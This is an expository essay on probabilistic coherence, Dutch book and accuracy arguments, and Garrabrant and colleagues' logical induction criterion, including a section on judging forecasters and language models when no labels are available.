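# Probabilistic coherence and logical induction as accounts of belief without labels

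## Judging beliefs when the right answers are not available

Probabilistic coherence and logical induction are two formal standards for judging beliefs before the right answers are available. Coherence, the older standard, requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. Its best-known defence is that anyone who breaks those laws will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Logical induction, proposed in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), is a standard for reasoners with limited time to think. It requires, very roughly, that no betting strategy a computer can work out quickly should make unlimited profit at the reasoner's expense. Both standards judge beliefs largely by how well they fit together. Philosophers and statisticians have long asked how far beliefs can be judged this way, and the question now has practical importance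 for people who build and test artificial intelligence.

### Credences, worlds and the laws of probability

Belief comes in degrees. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. A credence function assigns a credence to each statement under consideration, such as 0.8 to "it will rain tomorrow" and 0.2 to "it will stay dry". A label is the correct answer to a particular question and comes from outside the reasoner, such as somebody's report tomorrow evening that it rained.

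We can tell that some credence functions are flawed without knowing the right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of a person who is about to see a die roll and believes more strongly in a six than in an even number. Credences of 0.3 in a six and 0.2 in an even number would be flawed however the die landed, because every six is an even number.

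The general rule behind this uses the idea of a world, which is an assignment of true or false to every statement at once. A world is consistent if it breaks no rule of logic. Two statements H and E allow four combinations of true and false, but if H implies E, a world with H true and E false is inconsistent, which leaves three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives roughly these laws of probability for a finite number of worlds: no world has a negative credence, the credences of all the worlds sum to 1, and the credence of a statement is the sum of the credences of the worlds in which it is true. For example, if the world where H and E are both true has credence 0.2, the world where only E is true has 0.1, and the world where neither is true has 0.7, then H has credence 0.2 and E has 0.3. A credence function that obeys these laws is coherent. The die-watcher's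 numbers are incoherent because no assignment of credences to worlds that obeys these laws can produce them.

The same three worlds show what evidence does. Let H be general relativity and E the bending of starlight near the sun, which H implies and which Eddington's two expeditions observed during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. A reasoner who conditions on E drops the world without E to zero and scales up the other two, in proportion, until they sum to 1. In symbols, the new credence in H is

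Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E) = 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67.

These credences are invented, but the pattern is general. The credence in H more than triples because E was unexpected. If E had started at 0.9, the credence in H would have risen only from 0.2 to 0.22.

### Scoring beliefs once the labels are in

When labels are available, we can judge beliefs mostly by comparing them with the labels. One test is calibration. About three in ten of the statements to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.3 should be true. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner is a poor guide if things it rates at 30 percent happen 80 percent of the time. Real forecasters can be poorly calibrated too. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau, and when the stated chance was 80 percent or higher, it rained only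 half the time.

Brier's name stuck to a different measure. The Brier score is the squared gap between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over statements, with lower scores better. A credence of 0.7 in rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures.)

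The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration does not measure. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Someone who had said 0.3 every day would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. The actual forecaster, who could tell some wet days from dry ones, scored a better 0.095. The score also encourages forecasters to report their real opinion. A forecaster whose credence is p and who announces q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q = p. Brier wanted a way to check forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to shade them.

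### Two kinds of uncertainty

The source of a label depends on what the reasoner is unsure about. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program that an observer knows. The observer may still not know what the output will be. The input may depend on a coin toss the observer didn't see, in which case the uncertainty is empirical and can be resolved only by observation. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, and the observer hasn't done the calculation. That uncertainty is logical, and the observer can resolve it by thinking or by having a machine compute the answer.

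*Pi-high computing achievement* (Guinness World Records, 2026) reports a record of 314 trillion digits of pi, which took a single server nearly 110 days to compute. No one knows the digit in position 10^100. A sensible person gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7, while knowing that the digit is not a matter of chance.

The two kinds often occur together and are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known case from 1915. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's point of closest approach to the sun shifts at an odd rate. Einstein calculated that general relativity, unlike Newton's theory, entailed this fact, and he rightly became more confident in general relativity. Conditioning changes credences when new evidence arrives. On the usual reading of the rule, Einstein had no new evidence, because nobody had made a new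 observation, so his credence should not have changed.

A worse difficulty is that the laws of probability leave no room for logical uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then it is a 7 in every world that respects the rules of arithmetic. A coherent reasoner's credences in those worlds sum to 1, so the reasoner must be certain of the digit before doing any calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who obeys the laws and conditions on evidence) must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person's credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 is therefore, strictly speaking, incoherent. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. In a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty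 and that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed. Logical induction, introduced a year later, was an attempt at such a theory.

The important difference here is that a reasoner with enough time and paper can correct its own beliefs about logical questions by working out the labels, digit by digit, but it cannot produce any labels for the coin.

### Why anyone wants a test without labels

A forecast about 2028 can't be checked against the outcome until 2028. To help people learn something about the forecaster sooner, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote 3,000 checks for such forecasts. In other cases, the right answer never becomes available. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that a court that jails a suspect for fear of another crime will not find out whether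 the suspect would have committed it.

And some questions are too hard for the people who would have to answer them. In chess, for example, anyone can see who won a game, but no human player is strong enough to check a top engine's judgment of a particular position.

Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text, raise the same problem over a much wider range of questions. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gave an early description of it. A model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make mistakes that the raters cannot detect. Either model may have learned the truth, since truth is useful for predicting text, and still not state it.

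Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) measured one such gap in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators picked the man's 60 percent of the time. A language model using labels it had generated itself did so 80 percent of the time. If the model had been graded against the annotators' answers, many of the answers marked wrong would have been correct.

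### Fitting together, settling down and being true

Someone who inspects a reasoner's credences without labels might be checking whether the beliefs are coherent, whether they will converge, or whether they are true. Discussions easily shift from one of these questions to another.

Fit is the easiest to check. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 0.5 chance of winning the 2026 World Cup has to give it at least a 0.5 chance of surviving the group stage. If the second number is 0.4, Fluri and colleagues observe, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. They found similar inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine of superhuman strength. Rotating or mirroring certain positions, which makes no difference to the game, changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69 percent. A failed check is therefore much more informative than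 a passed one. The annotators with the blog posts illustrate why passing is weak evidence, since Wen and colleagues found their answers perfectly consistent with one another.

Beliefs settle when further thought or evidence stops changing them. Beliefs can be coherent every day and still never settle, as when somebody gives a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 one day, 0.8 and 0.2 the next, and keeps alternating. Beliefs can also settle into coherence too late to be useful. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner facing two incompatible claims about a program, that its output on the input 7 is 0 and that it is 1. The reasoner could be certain of both until the program finishes, and only then correct its beliefs. A reasoner can also settle on a falsehood, as when its credence in a false statement rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999.

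Whether beliefs are true depends on something outside them, and a check made without labels can be only loosely connected to their truth. In 1853 an English schoolmaster, William Shanks, published pi to 607 decimal places, calculated by hand. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) recounts how the mathematician Augustus De Morgan later noticed that the digits contained only 44 sevens, where an even spread would give about 61. De Morgan was more curious than troubled, and he did not need the right digits to notice the shortage. For any one digit, chance produces a gap that wide perhaps two or three times in a hundred, though with ten digits to look at, one of them will stray that far much more often. Shanks went on to 707 places, and *Dígitos de pi, una interpretación visual inspirada por Duchamp* (Alvy, 2025) repeats the story that his calculation turned out to be wrong from about the 527th.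 That mistake had very little to do with the shortage of sevens. Most of the shortage was already there in the correct digits, since the true first 500 decimals of pi contain 36 sevens instead of the expected 50.

The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging, but mixed. Paleka and colleagues found that language models with more consistent forecasts also had better Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities. They then built a forecaster that repaired its own inconsistencies, but its accuracy did not improve. This suggests that inconsistency is a symptom of poor forecasting rather than a cause of it.

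It is also hard to know when a label-free method has failed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods for getting true answers out of language models, several of which used no labels, on data they had made difficult in realistic ways. None of the methods was reliable, which the researchers could tell because they had labels for the test questions. Someone using the same methods on a task beyond human ability would have no such labels to show that the answers were wrong.

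Views differ on whether to expect coherent beliefs that settle over time to also be true. One view is that this asks too much, because coherence is the only standard of rational belief. Subjective Bayesians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, permit any coherent starting credences. Another view is that the right standard for reasoners with limited time is bounded inexploitability, which means that no efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profit from their beliefs. The most hopeful view is that agreement among beliefs can itself be evidence of truth, because, as Burns and colleagues argued, truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share.

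## Coherence as the whole standard of rational belief

The view that coherence is the only standard of rational belief grew out of the independent work of Frank Ramsey in Cambridge in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in Italy a few years later. Both began with betting. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it" (quoted in Joyce 1998, *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*), and a bet is one of the simplest actions. If a ticket pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and you would as happily buy it as sell it for 70 cents, your credence in rain is 0.7. On this account, a credence is a fair price. The only requirement for such prices to be rational is that nobody can combine trades at those prices into a sure loss for you. A set of bets that guarantees such a loss is called a Dutch book.

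The second half of the view is that rational belief requires nothing beyond coherence. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, compares probabilities to the opinions of spectators at a championship. Each spectator gives each team whatever chance of winning seems right, and the only ground for rejecting the numbers is that they fail to sum to 1. Most people would accept this about sport, but de Finetti held that it is equally true of every other subject, including those in which other theorists thought they had found objective probabilities. If one spectator gives a team 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, and both sets of numbers sum to 1, neither spectator has made a mistake, and there is no correct probability that one of them is closer to. The result will provide a label, but it will be 1 if the team wins and 0 if it doesn't, not a probability.

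A bent coin looks like a counterexample, because it seems to have a real chance of landing heads whether or not anyone knows that chance. De Finetti answered with a theorem. If, for sequences of every length, your credence in a sequence of tosses depends only on how many heads it contains and not on their order, then your credences are exactly those of someone who believes in a fixed, unknown chance and spreads credence over its possible values. Believing in the hidden chance makes no difference to any bet on the tosses, so de Finetti thought we could do without it, and he later adopted the slogan "probability does not exist".

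De Finetti took coherence to be the whole standard of rational belief, but Ramsey did not. Although Ramsey treated the laws of probability as laws of consistency, in the last part of *Truth and Probability* he also judges habits of forming beliefs by whether they lead to the truth. For example, someone who sees a yellow toadstool and expects it to be unwholesome should believe this to a degree that matches the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

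### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

The die-watcher from the earlier example has a credence of 0.3 in a six and 0.2 in an even number. A bookmaker sells this person a ticket that pays one dollar on a six for 30 cents, and buys from them a ticket that pays one dollar on an even number for 20 cents. Both prices are fair by the die-watcher's own credences, yet the die-watcher is 10 cents down before the die lands and will lose at least that much whatever the outcome. If the die lands on six, the two tickets cancel out, and if it lands on an odd number, neither pays, so the loss stays at 10 cents. If it lands on two or four, the die-watcher owes another dollar and loses $1.10 in total.

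The general result concerns additivity, the law that if two statements H and K can't both be true, the credence in "H or K" must be the sum of the credences in H and in K. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses three tickets. Suppose a reasoner has credence a in H, b in K and c in "H or K", where c is less than a + b. The bookmaker sells the reasoner a ticket on H for a and a ticket on K for b, and buys a ticket on "H or K" from the reasoner for c.

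| World | Reasoner collects on H and K | Reasoner pays out on "H or K" | Net result, including prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, K false | 1 | 1 | c − a − b |
| H false, K true | 1 | 1 | c − a − b |
| Both false | 0 | 0 | c − a − b |

The payouts cancel in every world, so the reasoner is left with c − a − b, which is negative. If c is greater than a + b, the bookmaker makes the same three trades in the opposite direction. The other laws are easier to prove. A reasoner with a negative credence would pay someone to take a ticket away. A reasoner whose credence in a certain truth is below 1 would sell a ticket for less than a dollar when it is certain to pay a dollar.

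In the simplest case, a reasoner has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. The reasoner buys a ticket on each for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket wins and pays 1.00, so the reasoner loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the reasoner for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

This would be a poor reason to be coherent if coherent people were equally exposed. They aren't, as John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955. The proof needs only expected values, as *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out. Let a coherent reasoner give credence w_i to world i and credence p_j to statement j. Write v_ij for the truth value of statement j in world i, and s_j for the number of tickets on it that the reasoner buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. In world i the reasoner's gain from n kinds of ticket is

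G_i = s_1(v_i1 − p_1) + s_2(v_i2 − p_2) + … + s_n(v_in − p_n).

For a coherent reasoner, the average gain over all the worlds, weighting each world by its credence w_i, is zero. This is because the average of v_ij is the total credence of the worlds in which statement j is true, which equals p_j, so every term in the sum averages to zero. The gains therefore cannot all be negative, and no set of bets at these prices loses in every world. For example, with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A, ten tickets on A cost 6 dollars. They gain 4 dollars with weight 0.6 and lose 6 dollars with weight 0.4, which averages to zero.

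This protection is limited. A coherent reasoner with zero credence in something possible will give away tickets on it, and can then lose money but never gain any. The theorem also covers only a finite number of bets placed at one time, so it doesn't settle what a bookmaker could do by trading both before and after the reasoner's credences change. And a coherent reasoner who is nearly certain of many falsehoods will lose a great deal to anyone better informed, though on de Finetti's view that reasoner is ignorant but not irrational.

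### Why a lost bet should count against a belief

Real people seldom meet a bookmaker like this one, and they can always decline to bet. They might even profit from incoherence. If somebody offered to buy both tickets at 0.60 each from the reasoner with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the reasoner would make a sure 0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and observes that it seems to support incoherence as strongly as the Dutch book supports coherence. He resolves this by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent reasoner with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both tickets at 0.60 and make the same 0.20, without being open to the sure loss.

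That removes the symmetry but not the underlying worry, which Joyce quotes from Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, that losing money has no bearing on whether one's beliefs are true. We also wouldn't want to call everyone who is vulnerable to a Dutch book irrational. For example, someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may sensibly be less than certain of it. They could then sell a ticket that has to pay a dollar for less than a dollar.

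The standard reply comes from Ramsey. The encyclopedia quotes his remark that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". The bookmaker is only a "dramatic device", in Brian Skyrms's phrase, for showing this. The pair of tickets on A and not-A is worth exactly a dollar, whatever happens. The reasoner with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 values that dollar at $1.20 as two tickets and at $1.00 as a dollar bill. These valuations contradict each other whether or not anybody exploits them. Ramsey moved further in this direction in a short 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he stopped treating degrees of belief as psychological facts about people and read them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

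I find this reply persuasive about prices and less so about beliefs.

Joyce replies that the inconsistency lies in what the reasoner wants or values, which leaves it unclear what is wrong with the beliefs. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, shares the concern that preferences are not clearly part of the study of knowledge and belief. To address it, Christensen imagines a "simple agent" who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Christensen argues that if incoherent credences justify this agent in accepting a set of bets that must lose money overall, the credences themselves are defective, and would be defective in anyone. According to the encyclopedia, the example shows only that the combination of those beliefs with those preferences is defective.

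De Finetti dealt with the problem more simply, by defining a credence as the price a person would quote. Joyce compares this to defining temperature as whatever thermometers measure. With that definition, we could never ask whether thermometers measure anything important, or whether two kinds of thermometer should agree.

A more technical objection is that the proof of additivity assumes that bets that are fair individually are also fair together. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not on both, because he could lose his bus fare. Wolfgang Schwarz makes the point more generally: a reasoner who cares about the net outcome of all the trades has no obvious reason to make all three. Defenders can make the stakes small or count them in units of utility instead of dollars. This resolves the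 bus example, but it assumes that the values of separate bets add up, and a person could have degrees of belief without accepting that.

Brian Hedden found a related assumption in the idea of a fair price. Suppose the reasoner with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A considers a ticket that costs 0.60 and pays 1 if A is true. The net gain is 0.40 if A is true, and the net loss is 0.60 if A is false. Weighting each outcome by its credence gives 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12, so the reasoner should refuse the ticket. The price looks fair only if we subtract the 0.60, as a cost paid for certain, from expected winnings of 0.6 × 1. The two calculations agree when the credences in A and not-A sum to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove. A defender of Ramsey could answer that two calculations of one bet's value ought to agree, and that their disagreement is the fault Ramsey had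 in mind. But the argument then applies to credences as a guide to valuing options, and it needs a further premise that all credences must play that role.

### Closeness to the truth

The second defence of coherence appeals to accuracy instead of money. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value. Unlike a guess, an estimate can be better or worse without being exactly right. If a baseball player gets five hits, an estimate of three is better than an estimate of two. Credences should therefore be as close as possible to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods.

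The earlier credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A have a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in both cases. (The Brier score averages the squared errors, which would halve these totals without changing any comparison.) So the reasoner could have been more accurate by changing to 0.5 and 0.5, and could have known this without any idea whether A was true. If A is true, the change makes the credence in A less accurate, but it improves the credence in not-A by more, so the total error still falls.

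De Finetti proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences have a lower total squared error in every world. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended this result to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by announcing their real credences, as they do with the Brier score. They also proved that if credences are coherent, no others do at least as well in every world. In their example, an event E cannot happen without another event F, so credences of 0.95 in E and 0.55 in F are incoherent. Credences of 0.6 in E and 0.9 in F do better in all three possible worlds. Their total squared error is 0.17 instead of 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 instead of 1.105 if only F does, and 1.17 instead of 1.205 if neither does.

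### The geometry of coherent credences

We can see why the theorem is true by plotting the credence in A along one side of a square and the credence in not-A along the other. The two consistent worlds are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between them. The reasoner's credences, (0.6, 0.6), are off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5).

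The same holds for any finite number of statements. A coherent credence in a statement is the total credence of the worlds in which it is true. This equals the average of its truth values across the worlds, weighted by their credences. So the coherent credence functions are exactly the weighted averages of the consistent worlds. For the die-watcher's two statements, "six" and "even", the worlds are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent credences fill the triangle with these corners. The die-watcher's credences, (0.3, 0.2), lie just outside it.

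Summed squared error is the square of the distance from the credences to the actual world. Call the incoherent point f, the nearest coherent point g and any consistent world v. The angle at g between the lines to f and v is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from g towards v would reach a coherent point closer to f, since v is itself coherent and the coherent points include the whole straight line between any two of them. This would contradict g being the nearest. The side from f to v is therefore the longest in the triangle, so f is farther from v than g is, whichever consistent world v is. In the 0.6 and 0.6 case the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the squared distances satisfy Pythagoras's theorem, 0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02. The die-watcher should move to (0.25, 0.25), which lowers the total error from 1.13 to 1.125 if the die shows a six, from 0.73 to 0.625 if it shows a two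 or a four, and from 0.13 to 0.125 otherwise.

A coherent f cannot be improved in this way. If g is at least as close as f to every world, it is also at least as close to every weighted average of worlds, because the difference between the two squared distances changes linearly as the target moves. A coherent f is itself one of those averages, so g must be at least as close to f as f is to itself, which means g equals f.

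The same geometry also gives the Dutch book. A straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two statements, always separates an incoherent point from the coherent ones, and its slope gives the bookmaker's stakes. In the example, the coordinates of every coherent point sum to 1, but the reasoner's sum to 1.2, so the reasoner would pay 1.20 for one ticket on each statement and get back 1.00. The betting test and the squared-error test therefore rule out exactly the same credences. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) sets out this equivalence for conditional probabilities as well. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures how incoherent credences are by their distance from the closest coherent ones.

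### Which measure of error?

The accuracy argument depends on how we measure error. If we add up the plain gaps between credences and truth values instead of their squares, incoherent credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A have a total error of 1 whether or not A is true, and so do coherent credences of 0.5 in each. No pair of credences does better in both cases, because every pair's total errors in the two cases sum to 2. With three statements, incoherent credences can be more accurate than coherent ones in every case. If exactly one of three lottery tickets will win, coherent credences of 1/3 in each have a total error of 4/3 whichever ticket it is, while incoherent credences of zero in all three have a total error of only 1.

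Predd and colleagues exclude the plain gap because it is not proper. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from announcing 0.6 but only 0.47 from announcing 0.65, so the measure rewards exaggeration. But that calculation gives the statement's negation a weight of 0.4, which again assumes that the two credences sum to 1. Joyce objects to an earlier accuracy argument by Roger Rosenkrantz on the same grounds, saying that expected accuracy makes sense only for people who are already coherent.

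Joyce therefore starts from six conditions on any reasonable measure of inaccuracy, none of which is stated in terms of expectations. Some are hard to dispute, such as the condition that moving one credence closer to the truth must reduce total inaccuracy. This condition excludes calibration as a measure of accuracy. Joyce imagines someone with credences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 in four statements, and strong evidence for the first two, who learns that exactly two of the four are true. The sensible response is to lower the last two credences nearly to zero. But lowering the first two to 0.5 would guarantee perfect calibration, even though it ignores the evidence.

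The condition that excludes the plain gap is more open to question. It requires that when two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is strictly more accurate than either. Joyce argues that if a change of opinion doesn't improve accuracy, repeating it shouldn't either. The plain gap is consistent with that principle, since moving from credences of 0 and 0 in A and not-A to 0.5 and 0.5, and then to 1 and 1, leaves the error at 1.0 throughout. It fails only the stricter requirement that the midpoint be more accurate. The plain gap does seem an obviously bad measure of accuracy, because it favours zero credence in all three lottery tickets when one of them must win, but anyone who finds this obvious is already relying on coherence.

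Proper scoring rules all reject the same credences and differ only in which credences would best replace them. In Joyce's example, someone has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.2 in its negation. The nearest coherent credences are 0.7 and 0.3 under squared error, and about 0.71 and 0.29 under the logarithmic rule, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the credence given to what turned out to be true.

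## Logical induction: resistance to every efficient trader

A coherent reasoner has to be certain of every theorem from the start, however long the proof. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950, and L. J. Savage and the philosopher Ian Hacking both took it up in 1967. This requirement makes the Dutch book test look much too strict, since anyone less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is open to a sure loss against a bookmaker who knows it has been proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit Ellery Eells with the point that nobody can avoid every Dutch book without being logically omniscient.

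Computers can't achieve this kind of omniscience either. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no program can compute credences for all the sentences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a credence of 1. Such a program could go through the sentences one at a time and add either the sentence or its negation to a list, always choosing one that kept the joint credence of everything on the list above zero. At least one of the two would always meet this condition. The list would answer every question in arithmetic and be consistent with the axioms, but by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem no program can generate such a list.

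If A implies B, a coherent reasoner must give B at least as much credence as A. Hacking proposed excusing reasoners who haven't yet proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't determine which credences those reasoners should have in the meantime. Someone who is almost sure, for no reason, that the digit of pi in position 10^100 is a 9 hasn't violated any proven implication, but we would still distrust their reasoning.

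*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes logical induction as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. The bookmaker has limited computing time to work out its bets, and the reasoner may suffer a sure loss as long as its losses don't grow without limit.

### Markets, proofs and traders

The definitions are based on an imaginary stock market in which the stocks are sentences. A share in a sentence, like a ticket in the earlier bets, is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence of credence functions, one for each day, and the credence in a sentence on a given day is the price of a share. We can picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. Writing the credences down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time.

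Meanwhile, a deductive process releases a growing finite set of accepted sentences. In the standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if it makes all of that day's accepted sentences true and respects the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may still contain a contradiction that the deductive process hasn't exposed. Before anyone calculates the 87,653rd digit of pi, for example, there are plausible worlds in which it is a 7 and plausible worlds in which it is a 4, although only one of these is mathematically possible. This is how the framework leaves room for ignorance of logic. (Mercier and colleagues, who don't discuss logical induction, suggest that inconsistent worlds of roughly this sort might be a way around their own result.)

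A trader is a strategy that produces an order for shares every day, based on all the prices so far, including that day's. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, which rules out exponential growth.

To value a trader's holdings we have to choose a world. Let T_i(A) be the number of shares of sentence A that the trader buys on day i, with a negative number for sales, and let P_i(A) be the price. Let W(A) be 1 if A is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth in W at the end of day n is the sum, over every day i up to n and every sentence A, of

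T_i(A) × (W(A) − P_i(A)).

The trader's plausible net worths on day n are the values of this sum in all the worlds plausible on that day. A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means it risks a limited amount and can gain an unlimited amount. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

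### Pricing 1 + 1 = 2 at fifty cents

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day forever and a trader that buys one share each day. Suppose the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10.

| End of day | Shares held | Total paid | Net worth if 1 + 1 = 2 is false | Net worth if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
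| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | no longer plausible | $5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | no longer plausible | $50.00 |

The trader's plausible net worth never falls below −$4.50. From day 10 on, each new share costs fifty cents and is worth a dollar, so the trader gains fifty cents a day without limit, and the market isn't a logical inductor.

Small changes to the example show how lenient the definition is. If the reasoner raised the price to a dollar on day 1,000 and kept it there, the trader's gains would stop at $499.50. The trader would not have exploited the market, even though the reasoner had mispriced a proved sentence for almost a thousand days. If the axioms neither proved nor refuted the sentence, worlds in which it is false would remain plausible forever. The trader's worst plausible net worth would then fall by fifty cents every day without limit, so a reasoner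 may leave such a sentence at 0.50 permanently.

A trader can still make money from sentences that the axioms never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine two sentences, A and B, where the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither sentence. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for a total of five dollars. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", at least one sentence is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least ten dollars. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase indefinitely.

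### Why orders must change smoothly with prices

The definition of a trader also requires its orders to be continuous in the prices, so a tiny change in price can make only a tiny change in the order.

The market has to set prices that traders can't exploit, but what the traders do depends on those prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Buyers would profit at any price below 50 cents, because the sentence would be true, and sellers would profit at 50 cents or more, because it would be false. A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one would therefore make money at every price.

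Continuity rules out this strategy but allows others close to it. A trader could buy one share at 49 cents or below, sell one at 51 cents or above, and shift steadily from buying to selling in between. It would do nothing at exactly 50 cents, so the market can avoid losing money to it by setting that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices.

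Within this limit, traders can build their orders from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by numbers kept at 1 or above. One of the paper's examples compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A". If A is cheaper by some amount d, the trader buys d shares of A and sells d shares of "not not A". The payouts cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps d² dollars. With prices of 0.50 and 0.60, the profit is one cent, which the trader can collect every day if the gap never closes.

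### The main theorems and the traders that prove them

To prove that logical inductors have a property, Garrabrant and colleagues nearly always describe an efficient trader that would exploit any market that lacks the property.

A logical inductor's credence in any given sentence converges to a fixed value over time. If a reasoner's credence instead alternated forever between 0.3 and 0.8, a trader could buy a share at 30 cents, sell it the next day at 80 cents, and make 50 cents every two days. But the trader must limit its risk to meet the definition of exploitation. If it bought and sold ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand, it would profit on every batch, but the amount at risk would grow without limit. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share. It needs no information about whether the sentence is true, or even about what the deductive process has released.

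The settled credences are also coherent. The proof of additivity reuses the three tickets from the Dutch book theorem. Suppose A and B can't both be true, but the credence in "A or B" settles more than some fixed amount e below the sum of the credences in A and in B. After some day s, the gap between the prices is at least e every day, and the deductive process has released enough to show that A and B exclude each other. From then on, a trader can buy a share of "A or B" and sell one each of A and B every day, gaining at least e each time. The trader doesn't need to work out when to begin, because s can be a number written into its program. The criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader, including the one with the right s.

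A simple method is enough to settle on the right answers eventually. A reasoner could give every sentence a credence of zero, work through all possible proofs in order, and raise a sentence's credence to 1 when it found a proof. It would end up certain of exactly the theorems, but it would never raise its credence in a theorem before proving it.

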